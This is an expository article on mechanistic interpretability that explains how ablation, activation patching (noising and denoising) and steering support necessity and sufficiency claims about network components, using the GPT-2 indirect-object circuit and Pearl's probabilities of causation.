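# Necessity and sufficiency claims from ablation, activation patching and steering

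## The four interventions and the claims drawn from them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal computation. Its main experimental method is intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal value while the network is running and observes the effect on the output. Based on these experiments, researchers call an internal part of a network "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour, and such claims now influence arguments about what an AI system is trying to achieve.

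Most of the evidence for necessity and sufficiency claims comes from four interventions: ablation, noising, denoising and steering. Each acts on a component, which is any internal part of a model whose activation (its value during a run) a researcher can overwrite. A component can be a layer's output, an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature, or a direction in the space of activations.

### The forward pass

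A transformer, the design behind most current language models, reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each prediction takes one forward pass, in which the model turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this process in terms of a residual stream, which is the running sum, at each token position, of the original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it.

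A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is a block of neurons. The heads move information between positions. At each token, a head reads from the vectors of earlier tokens, weighted by how strongly it attends to each, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The MLP then processes each position separately and adds its own result. Because the heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place.

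After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If one token's logit is *g* higher than another's, that token is therefore *e*<sup>*g*</sup> times as probable.

### The standing example

The obvious next word in the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing name is the indirect object of the second sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs it. They measured the logit difference, which is the score of the correct name minus the score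 of the other one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues trace something close to this procedure to 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads produce much the same signal through a different mechanism. At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass that signal to the name movers, which then attend less to "John". The name movers, also at "to", attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy whatever name they attend to into the output.

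Two negative name movers attend to the names as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to, such as "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid a high loss when its prediction is wrong. They also found backup name movers, which copy the name when a researcher disables the regular ones. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

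The evidence for these roles also comes largely from interventions. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the name movers. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with the one it had made on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Patching three of the heads greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching two others, the negative name movers, greatly raised it.

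### What each intervention does to the sentence

Take one of the name movers, head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero), at the final word "to".

Ablation replaces the output of head 9.9 with a value that carries no information about this particular sentence. The researcher first runs the model on the sentence without edits and records the logit difference. In a second run on the same sentence, the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, or with its average output over many reference sentences, and lets all later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The result is the change in logit difference between the two runs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the replacement kept the information that a name belongs there and removed only which name it is.

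Noising needs a second sentence. The original is the clean input, and the corrupted input could be "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the corrupted sentence and saves the output of head 9.9 at "to", then runs the clean sentence and overwrites the head's output with the saved one. The researcher again measures how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls.

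Activation patching traces only the difference between the two inputs, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Both sentences above are English, call for a name, and repeat a name, so a component that responds to only one of those features has nearly the same activation in both runs, and the swap barely changes it. To find the components that detect repetition, a researcher needs a different corrupted sentence, such as "John and Mary … Alice", in which no name occurs twice.

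Denoising reverses the direction of the copy. The researcher saves activations from the clean sentence, then writes one of them into a run on the corrupted sentence. Without the patch, the corrupted run favours "John", and the researcher measures how far the single clean activation restores the preference for "Mary".

Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, did this on a near-identical pair of sentences. He copied over the whole residual stream at one position and one layer at a time, for every combination of the two. In the early layers, the effect was at the second subject, the only word that differs between the sentences. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the final word without appearing at any position in between. The four S-inhibition heads are in those two layers. Nanda notes that the experiment tracks where the information about the second subject is, but doesn't show what the model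 computes with it. The same result would fit a different mechanism, in which some head first carries the subject's name to the end of the sentence and the model checks for repetition only there.

Steering adds to an activation where the other three interventions overwrite it. In symbols, the researcher replaces an activation *h* with

*h* + *αd*,

where *d* is a chosen direction and *α* its strength. For the standing sentence, one could obtain *d* by averaging the residual stream at "to" over many sentences that call for "Mary" and subtracting the average over sentences that call for "John". The researcher then runs the corrupted sentence, adds *αd* at one layer, and records the logit difference as *α* grows. The prompt need not belong to the task at all. People often steer on unrelated text and read the model's continuation instead of a logit difference.

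The experimenter chooses the steering strength, and the range can be wide. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests a direction that separates one language from another inside a model, multiplying the average displacement between the two languages by factors from 0 to 30. Because a large push might disturb the model whatever its direction, the experiment includes random directions of matching length as a control.

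The different procedures can be placed on one scale. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes any value written into a component by its position relative to the component's values on a clean input and its corrupted partner. The clean value is +1, the corrupted value is −1 and the midpoint is 0. In an invented example, a head's output along some direction is 3 on the clean sentence and −1 on the corrupted one, so the midpoint is 1. Noising writes the corrupted value, −1, into the clean run, which is a dose of −1. Zero ablation writes 0, which is a dose of −0.5, on the corrupted side of the midpoint. Steering that pushes the output down to −3 is a dose of −2, outside the range between the two sentences' values.

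Ahmad and colleagues use the scale to reinterpret the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose, and all seven already opposed the signal before any ablation. On this account, a deletion releases existing opposition, and no dormant head needs to switch on. The other three heads did not fit the pattern, so the account covers most of these heads but not the whole circuit.

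The table sets the four interventions side by side.

| Intervention | Source of the written value | Run that receives it | Question | Common reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | No single run: zeros, or an average over many inputs | Clean sentence | Does the behaviour break without this component's information? | Necessity |
| Noising | Corrupted sentence | Clean sentence | Does the behaviour break when this component carries the other sentence's information? | Necessity |
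| Denoising | Clean sentence | Corrupted sentence | Does the behaviour return when only this component is clean? | Sufficiency |
| Steering | A direction and a strength chosen in advance | Any sentence, often one without the behaviour | Does the behaviour appear when the researcher adds this direction? | Sufficiency |

### The common reading

The last column gives the usual interpretation. Its standard statement comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, who write that denoising shows which activations are "sufficient to restore" a behaviour and noising shows which are "necessary to maintain" it. In a post the year before, Nanda had written that copying from clean to corrupted finds sufficient activations and copying in the other direction finds necessary ones. He thought sufficiency was the stronger evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric, and that passing one does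 not imply passing the other.

Later writers have applied the pairing to ablation and steering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, cautiously states that ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" and steering suggests sufficiency "in a context". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda for the distinction and builds two scores on it. The sufficiency score measures how often injecting learned features into neutral inputs switches a classifier's verdict to the target relation. The necessity score measures how often removing those features from inputs that contain the relation stops the classifier from reporting it.

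The word "sufficient" covers both denoising and steering, although they use different kinds of activation. In denoising, the researcher writes in an activation that the model produced on a real sentence, whereas in steering the researcher composes a sum that may be unlike anything the model ever produces. Much of the later difficulty with steering evidence starts with using the same word for both.

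Researchers also disagree about how much these experiments prove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents activation patching as a route to "definitive causal claims". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that it supports much weaker claims. Their example is refusal, in which a model declines harmful requests. If overwriting an activation changes how often the model refuses, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. The narrower reading is safer because every procedure described above measures an effect on particular inputs.

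### Overlapping names

These procedures have other names in the original papers. Activation patching is the umbrella term for copying an activation from one run into another, in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as alternative names, but these terms have different histories, and some writers still use them more narrowly.

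*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought causal mediation analysis from statistics into the study of language models. The paper changes the gender in a prompt and measures how much of the resulting change in output passes through a given component. To measure the natural indirect effect, it keeps the original prompt but gives the component the activation it would have had under the changed prompt. This copies an activation from one run to another, and it counts as noising or denoising depending on which prompt is called clean. To measure the natural direct effect, the paper changes the prompt but holds the component at its original activation.

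Causal tracing began as a more specific procedure in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which investigated where a model recalls facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The researchers added random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", then restored single clean activations and checked whether the model recovered the answer "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. This is a denoising experiment because the noise goes into the input and the component receives a clean value.

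*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses "causal tracing" in that narrow sense. Others use it for any denoising, and *Agentic Large Language Models* treats it as a synonym for activation patching in general. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping the name.

Ahmad and colleagues define an "interchange intervention" as setting a component to the value it takes on some source input, so the term covers both noising and denoising. "Resample ablation" usually means noising, though the replacement may come from a randomly drawn input rather than a matched one. Readers have to check which run supplied the activation and which received it to know which claim a result could support.

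### Why claims about goals rest on these experiments

A goal attribution is the claim that a system's behaviour is directed at a particular outcome. Behaviour alone seldom settles such a claim, because two systems with different aims can act identically whenever the same action serves both aims. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that behaviour alone admits several interpretations. Finding an internal state that correlates with the supposed goal helps only a little, because a state can correlate with an outcome without influencing what the system does. Researchers who want to claim that an internal state directs the behaviour therefore edit the state. If the system stops pursuing the outcome when they remove the state, or starts when they insert it, they have evidence of influence, which they tend to describe in terms of necessity and sufficiency.

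## What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean for a component

In logic, necessity and sufficiency are claims about every case. A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A, and A is sufficient for B if A never occurs without B. One counterexample refutes either claim, and counterexamples are easy to find in a neural network. The three name movers in GPT-2 small are not logically necessary for the answer "Mary", because the model mostly keeps its preference when researchers knock them out. They are not logically sufficient either, because a researcher can leave them untouched and reverse the answer by overwriting a later layer.

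A paper that calls a head "necessary" must therefore mean something weaker. It may be making a causal claim about particular cases, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed as a probability, or an operational claim about how much a score changes in a patching experiment. One claim can be true and the other false on the same data.

### Causes that are neither

Ordinary causes fail the logical test too. J. L. Mackie's 1965 essay *Causes and Conditions* considers a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit was neither sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler, nor necessary, since houses burn down for other reasons. Mackie called it an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler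 together produce a fire, and the other two would not without the short circuit.

Many components seem to be causes of this type. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied ESM2-8M, a six-layer model that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Nearly all proteins begin with methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position is hidden. One attention head in layer 6 produced that prediction alone in 5% of sequences, a head in layer 1 did so in 50%, and the two together did so in 100%. Removing the layer-6 head from the full model broke the prediction in about 65% of sequences, so in the rest some other part of the model was enough. For many sequences, then, the layer-6 head is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, but that pair is not the only set of components that can produce the prediction.

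Neuroscientists have argued for years over the phrase "necessary and sufficient". They typically apply it to a group of neurons when silencing them stops a behaviour and stimulating them starts it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that in logic the phrase asserts an equivalence, which these experiments cannot establish. Moreover, silencing tests what the neurons do in natural behaviour, while stimulation tests what an artificial burst of activity can provoke. Yoshihara and Yoshihara recommend "indispensable and inducing" instead, and would rather have authors spell out what the experiment showed.

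Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*, makes the more basic objection that showing the behaviour would have differed had the neurons behaved differently does not explain the behaviour, however carefully researchers word the result. Better definitions answer Yoshihara and Yoshihara's objection but not this one. Artificial networks do have one advantage here, because denoising gives a component a value it actually took, whereas stimulation rarely does this for a neuron.

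### Pearl's three probabilities

Let *x* mean that a component carries its clean value and *x*′ that it carries its corrupted one. Let *y* mean that the behaviour occurs and *y*′ that it does not. A subscript marks a value that someone forces on the component, so *y*<sub>*x*</sub> means "the behaviour would occur if the component were set to its clean value". Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, give three definitions:

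- Probability of necessity: PN = P(*y*′<sub>*x*′</sub> | *x*, *y*)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(*y*<sub>*x*</sub> | *x*′, *y*′)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(*y*<sub>*x*</sub>, *y*′<sub>*x*′</sub>)

PN looks at cases where the component was clean and the behaviour occurred, and gives the chance that the behaviour would have failed with the corrupted value. PS looks at cases where the component was corrupted and the behaviour was absent, and gives the chance that the clean value would have produced it. PNS covers all cases and gives the chance that the behaviour follows the component both ways. Tian and Pearl connect the three with a lemma:

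PNS = P(*x*, *y*) · PN + P(*x*′, *y*′) · PS

The average rates of a behaviour under each intervention do not determine PNS. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 80% of runs when a researcher forces the component to its clean value, and in 50% when the researcher forces the corrupted value. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (2022) gives the lower bound available from experiments alone as the difference between the two rates, here 30%. The upper bound is the smaller of 80% and the share of runs in which the behaviour is absent under the corrupted value, which is 50%. PNS could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, because some inputs may respond to the component in the opposite direction and offset others in the average.

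In medicine the uncertainty remains because no patient can both take a drug and go without it, but a network can process the same input twice. Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual about one specific input, which average effects cannot establish, and they ask for a model that specifies what stays fixed. For a deterministic forward pass, the network itself provides most of that model. Once the researcher has chosen the replacement value and decided whether later components may recompute, a second run settles whether the component was necessary, though only for that input.

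### The operational scores

Patching papers usually report how far a measure moves. Let *m* be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let *S* be a component or a set of components. The necessity effect is the share of the clean–corrupted gap that disappears when a researcher noises *S*:

*N*(*S*) = [*m*(clean) − *m*(clean, *S* noised)] / [*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)]

The sufficiency effect is the share of the same gap that returns when a researcher denoises *S*:

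*R*(*S*) = [*m*(corrupted, *S* denoised) − *m*(corrupted)] / [*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)]

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean sentence and −3 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6. If noising a head lowers the clean run from +3 to 0, then *N* = 3/6 = 0.5. If denoising the same head raises the corrupted run from −3 to −1.5, then *R* = 1.5/6 = 0.25. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, *N* measures how far the head is "necessary to maintain" the behavior, and *R* how far it is "sufficient to restore" it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, implements the same pairing in a software library for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

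Both scores correspond to effects in causal mediation analysis. If the corrupted input is the starting prompt, the numerator of *R* is the natural indirect effect, and the numerator of *N* is the full gap minus the natural direct effect.

Neither score has to lie between 0 and 1. Disrupting the negative name movers in GPT-2 small raises the logit difference, which makes their *N* negative. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) patched in only the features that a model shares between predicting an answer and writing out its reasoning, and found an average recovery of 1.05. The paper suggests that the patch also removed features that had been interfering with the answer. It calls the shared features "both necessary and sufficient", but a recovery above 1 means that the patched run does something the original did not.

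*N* also differs from the size of a component's direct contribution to the output. Nadaf compared these measures in two reward models and found mean rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027. Even when a component adds a lot to the final score, the rest of the network may compensate for its loss.

### What the scores depend on

The formulas contain an input pair, a replacement value and an output measure, and changing any of them can change whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient. The choice of corrupted sentence for the IOI task was one example. Replacing a component's output with zeros may do more damage than replacing it with its average. The measure may also be taken from something other than the model's output. The scores in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* come from a separate classifier, so the paper makes no causal claim about the tokens the model predicts.

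Whether a component counts as necessary also depends on how many positions the edit covers. When Jedryszek and Crook zeroed parts of their protein model only at the hidden position, only the loss of the layer-6 attention block caused widespread failure, in 91% of sequences. When they zeroed each part at every position, the early-layer MLPs were also necessary. Those MLPs build the representation of a special start-of-sequence token, which the layer-6 head reads. The narrower edit left that representation intact, so zeroing the MLPs did not cause widespread failure.

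A researcher also has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models learn to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". It ranks neurons by their estimated support for the right verb and takes the smallest top-ranked group whose necessity and sufficiency scores both reach 50%. In the model Pythia-1b, that group had 42 neurons at training step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. Using the same threshold makes the two steps comparable, but at 50%, up to half of each effect could still depend on something else. A 90% threshold would normally require a larger group.

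The average of *N* over many prompts also doesn't show how often a head is necessary for the right answer. Suppose the average is 0.4, with the same gap from +3 to −3 as before. If every prompt scores 0.4, noising the head lowers the logit difference from +3 to +0.6 each time and the model never changes its answer, so the head is never necessary. If half the prompts score 0.8 and half score 0, noising lowers the logit difference to −1.8 on the first half, where the model switches to the wrong name, and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The head is then necessary on half the prompts.

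### Joint results on the same example

Scoring each example separately avoids the problem. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked for the country's capital. They repeated the question with a plain grey image and kept the examples that the model got right with the flag and wrong without it. They then edited the model's activations along a chosen set of directions. An example passed the necessity test if writing the grey-image values into the flag run made the right answer wrong, and the sufficiency test if writing the flag values into the grey-image run made the wrong answer right. They report the share of examples that pass each test and the share that pass both.

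With 35 directions associated with the country, the edit recovered about 85% of the answers, but only 15% of examples passed both the sufficiency and necessity tests. The necessity rate must be between 15% and 30%, since at most the 15% of examples where the edit failed to recover the answer could pass the necessity test alone. For most flags, the country directions could restore the right capital, but the model could also reach it without them. Huang and Wang suggest that other components support the original answers. By contrast, directions for the capital itself were also sufficient in most examples where they were necessary.

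This joint rate differs from Pearl's PNS, despite the similar names. If we pool the flag runs and the grey runs, half the pool has the clean value and the right answer, and half has the corrupted value and a wrong answer, so by Tian and Pearl's lemma PNS is the unweighted average of the two pass rates. For the country directions, PNS is between 50% and 57.5%, while the joint rate is 15%. PNS measures how often the answer follows the component within a single run, flag or grey. Huang and Wang's rate counts an example only if the answer follows the component in both of its runs, which is much harder to satisfy when the rest of the network carries useful information in one run and not in the other.

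*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also applies Pearl's probabilities to steps of written reasoning. The method first checks that a full chain leads to the right answer. It then replaces one step at a time, has a model write new continuations, and drops the step if enough of the new versions still succeed. Because the original chain is known to succeed, PNS can be determined exactly and equals one minus the success rate of the altered chain. On grade-school maths problems, one version cut the average chain from 113.8 tokens to 26.6 while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Most steps in the original chains were unnecessary, although the chains as a whole were sufficient.

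*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) finds a similar gap in the input features that models cite when explaining a decision. The order in which Sonnet 5 listed the features correlated about equally with their measured necessity in two tasks (0.571 and 0.573). Its correlation with their measured sufficiency was 0.273 in one task and 0.698 in the other.

### The complement rule

Noising one part of a network can be the same experiment as denoising the rest. This happens when the network divides into a set *S* and everything else, *T*, which form separate paths from input to output. Both receive the input, neither uses anything the other computes, and their results are combined only at the end. In this notation, *m*(1, 1) is the measure when both carry clean values, *m*(0, 0) when both carry corrupted ones, and *m*(0, 1) when *S* is corrupted and *T* is clean.

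Noising *S* starts from (1, 1) and corrupts *S*, which gives (0, 1). Denoising *T* starts from (0, 0) and cleans *T*, which also gives (0, 1). With Δ = *m*(1, 1) − *m*(0, 0) for the full gap,

*N*(*S*) = [*m*(1, 1) − *m*(0, 1)] / Δ

*R*(*T*) = [*m*(0, 1) − *m*(0, 0)] / Δ

and the two add up to 1. If noising *S* destroys 70% of the gap, the rest of the network is sufficient for the other 30%. The result does not require the two paths to contribute additively, because both formulas refer to the same hybrid run.

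Ablating *S* tests whether *S* is necessary and, in the same run, whether what remains is sufficient, so the shorthand "ablation tests necessity" is incomplete. For ablation, the corrupted baseline is a run with everything ablated. If the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, they have evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, since a different circuit might pass the same test. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a circuit this way, using noising and prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

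Yao and colleagues describe the two standard tests of a circuit in similar terms. A circuit is faithful if ablating its complement preserves performance, and complete if ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every component under study. Completeness is close to their necessity score. They did not use faithfulness, because the complement of a single neuron or head is hard to define.

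The rule relates *S* to the rest of the network and leaves open how *N*(*S*) compares with *R*(*S*). Under the same split,

*N*(*S*) − *R*(*S*) = [*m*(1, 1) − *m*(0, 1) − *m*(1, 0) + *m*(0, 0)] / Δ

The right-hand side is the interaction between *S* and *T*. It is zero when their effects add, positive when the behaviour needs both (an AND structure), and negative when either alone is enough (an OR structure).

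### Why the rule fails in a chain

Transformer components rarely form separate paths, since each layer reads what earlier layers wrote. In the simplest chain, component A reads the input, B reads only A, and the output depends only on B. The S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small roughly form such a chain. The table shows what happens when later components recompute as usual.

| Test | Value of A | Value of B | Output | Score |
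|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A in the clean run | Corrupted | Corrupted, recomputed from A | Corrupted | *N*(A) = 1 |
| Denoise B in the corrupted run | Corrupted | Clean, written in | Clean | *R*(B) = 1 |
| Noise B in the clean run | Clean | Corrupted, written in | Corrupted | *N*(B) = 1 |
| Denoise A in the corrupted run | Clean | Clean, recomputed from A | Clean | *R*(A) = 1 |

*N*(A) and *R*(B) add up to 2, not 1 as the complement rule requires. The two tests produce different hybrid runs, because noising A also corrupts B, whereas denoising B leaves B clean. A researcher can restore the rule by holding B at its clean value while noising A. The output then stays clean, so *N*(A) falls to 0 and the sum is 1, but the experiment now measures only A's direct effect on the output, and A has none. Researchers who claim that A is necessary therefore need to specify whether B could change when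 they noised A.

Both A and B pass both tests, so calling a component "necessary and sufficient" does not mean it is the only place where the network computes the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that late components restore behaviour easily because an activation saved from a clean run already reflects clean activations from all earlier layers. In the extreme case, the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer scores 1 on *N* and *R* for any behaviour read from the next-token prediction, because the prediction depends only on that activation. Huang and Wang replaced whole internal states as a reference condition, which redirected every answer in every task they tried.

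Chains also affect the test of a whole circuit. If a researcher noises everything outside the circuit, its later components must compute their values from the earlier components' outputs and corrupted input from outside. Denoising the circuit instead gives every component in it a value copied from a run of the intact model. A circuit can therefore pass the denoising test even if it lacks a part it needs to compute those values itself.

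### Definitions in recent papers

Recent papers use "necessary" and "sufficient" for different experiments. Yao and colleagues measure necessity by mean ablation and sufficiency by exchanging activations between the singular and plural sentences. Their sufficiency formula has the form of *N* if the sentence receiving the activation is treated as the clean input, and the form of *R* if it is treated as the corrupted input. Either label is defensible because both sentences are grammatical, the model handles both correctly, and the same experiment breaks the preference for "is" and creates a preference for "are".

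Their necessity score also uses a different denominator. It divides the drop by the clean value alone, so a score of 1 means the model has no preference left, whereas *N* = 1 means it has the opposite preference. If the clean and corrupted values are +3 and −3, an ablation that leaves 0 scores 1 on their scale and 0.5 on the scale of *N*. They apply the same 50% threshold to ablation and exchange, but on this pair the ablation meets it by lowering the preference to +1.5, while the exchange has to lower it to 0.

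*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests sufficiency and necessity on different languages. A set of features counts as sufficient if adding it improves a model's reasoning in a language with little training data, and as necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in a language with a lot. Adding features taken from English raised Gemma-2-9B's score on Korean maths problems from 49.20% to 52.41%, which closed 42% of the gap with its English score of 56.91%. Suppressing the features selected for the Korean comparison lowered the English score to 50.16%, against 55.09% for random features, so the "necessary" features account for less than seven percentage points of accuracy. Song and colleagues say that they do not mean logical necessity or sufficiency, and they use the term "partially sufficient", which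 fits their results better.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examines a model that classifies inputs as malicious or benign. The paper tests sufficiency by patching a group of paths with activations from a malicious example, and necessity by ablating a group of heads. It allows that a route may be sufficient but not strictly necessary, because the model has backup pathways, and that a route may be necessary in a narrow setting but transfer poorly to another run.

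Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" more loosely than any of these. They call an intervention on *S* sufficient if it shifts the model's average output at all. A noising run that breaks a behaviour would qualify, although Heimersheim and Nanda would count it as evidence of necessity. Joshi and colleagues also rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They based these ratings largely on the claims' verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and acknowledge that some authors may use these words by convention, without intending the stronger claim.

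## Why noising and denoising disagree

Noising tests a component while the rest of the network is clean, and denoising tests it while the rest is corrupted. When a component's effect depends on what other components are doing, one of *N* and *R* can be 1 while the other is 0. A researcher who runs only one test will then miss part of the mechanism.

### AND, OR and addition

Suppose components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output. A and B each carry the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C may need both inputs (AND), need only one of them (OR), or take their average (equal addition). The table gives the output for each combination and the resulting scores for A. B has the same scores by symmetry.

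| Structure | A and B clean | Only B clean | Only A clean | Neither clean | *N*(A) | *R*(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal addition | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With AND, corrupting A stops C even though B is clean, while cleaning A does nothing because B is still corrupted. With OR, B keeps C going when A fails, and A can start C by itself. With addition, A is worth the same half whatever B does. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising is the better search tool for AND structures and denoising for OR structures. (Their paragraph on the OR case twice prints "denoising" where the logic requires "noising", so it is safer to work from the table.)

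The scores need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of credit for the behaviour. If C required ten inputs at once, each would have *N* = 1 and the scores would add up to 10. If any one of ten inputs were enough, each would have *N* = 0, even though together the ten account for everything C does.

The labels also depend on which sentence the researcher calls clean. Swapping the two sentences turns every noising run into a denoising run, so *N* and *R* swap and an AND becomes an OR. In pairs like Yao and colleagues' singular and plural sentences, either sentence can count as clean, so the same component can be called "necessary but not sufficient" or "sufficient but not necessary". The distinction means more when the corrupted input lacks the behaviour, as an IOI sentence with three unrelated names does.

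### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the asymmetry with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two components of the model matter. An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the score of "Prize".

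The corrupted prompt first consists of two random words. Noising any one of the four parts (the two word vectors, the head and the neuron) breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron needs both the head's output and the vector for "Peace" (an AND). Restoring the head's output alone brings information about "Nobel" to the second position, but the word there is still random, so the neuron does not respond.

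Corrupting only "Nobel" changes the result. If the corrupted prompt is "X Peace", where X is a random word, "Peace" is the same in both runs, so restoring the head alone brings back "Prize". The scores below follow from the circuit as described.

| Part | *N*, two random words | *R*, two random words | *N*, "X Peace" | *R*, "X Peace" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Nobel" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector for "Peace" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
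| Head L0H0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron L1N42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The head's classification changes from "not sufficient" to "sufficient" although the model has not changed. "Peace" drops out because it no longer differs between the two inputs.

Like other late components, the neuron passes the denoising test because its saved activation already reflects clean values upstream. In general, denoising restores a behaviour when the restored parts form a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that together carry all the relevant information to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference by patching individual connections. Denoising two of them, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the behaviour because the head then recomputes its output correctly. To keep the behaviour while noising everything else, the researcher has to leave those two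 connections clean and also the one from the head to the neuron.

### What this means for circuit searches

Researchers now mostly use algorithms to search for circuits. These algorithms usually return a set of edges, and each edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) works out which edges such a search will miss. It describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, each with a receiving component B and sending components A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and so on. In an AND gate, B is active only if all the senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, B is the sum of the senders' contributions.

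They illustrate the gates with a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads each output 1. The next step applies a function to the sum of the outputs, *x*. The function is built from ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU(*x* − 1) the heads form an AND gate, and with 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) they form an OR gate. The heads are the same in both cases, so the gate depends on how the next step combines their outputs. For the ADDER gate, the second head outputs 1.5 and the next step passes the sum on unchanged. *N* and *R* are then both 0.4 for the first head and 0.6 for the second.

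The table combines two corollaries, one about what a search finds and the other about the smallest set of edges that achieves the best possible faithfulness or completeness.

| Gate | Edges found by noising | Edges found by denoising | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One or none | All | One |
| OR | One or none | All | One | All |
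| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

The entry "one or none" depends on the search method. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, tests edges one at a time and permanently removes any whose removal barely changes the output. At an OR gate, it removes the first edge it tests because the second still works, and then it has to keep the second, so the edge that survives depends on the search order. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect from gradients while all the other edges stay intact, so both OR edges look unimportant and it finds neither. Edge Pruning, the third method that Chen and colleagues consider, learns which edges to keep under a penalty on the number kept. It keeps one OR edge, and which one depends on its random starting values.

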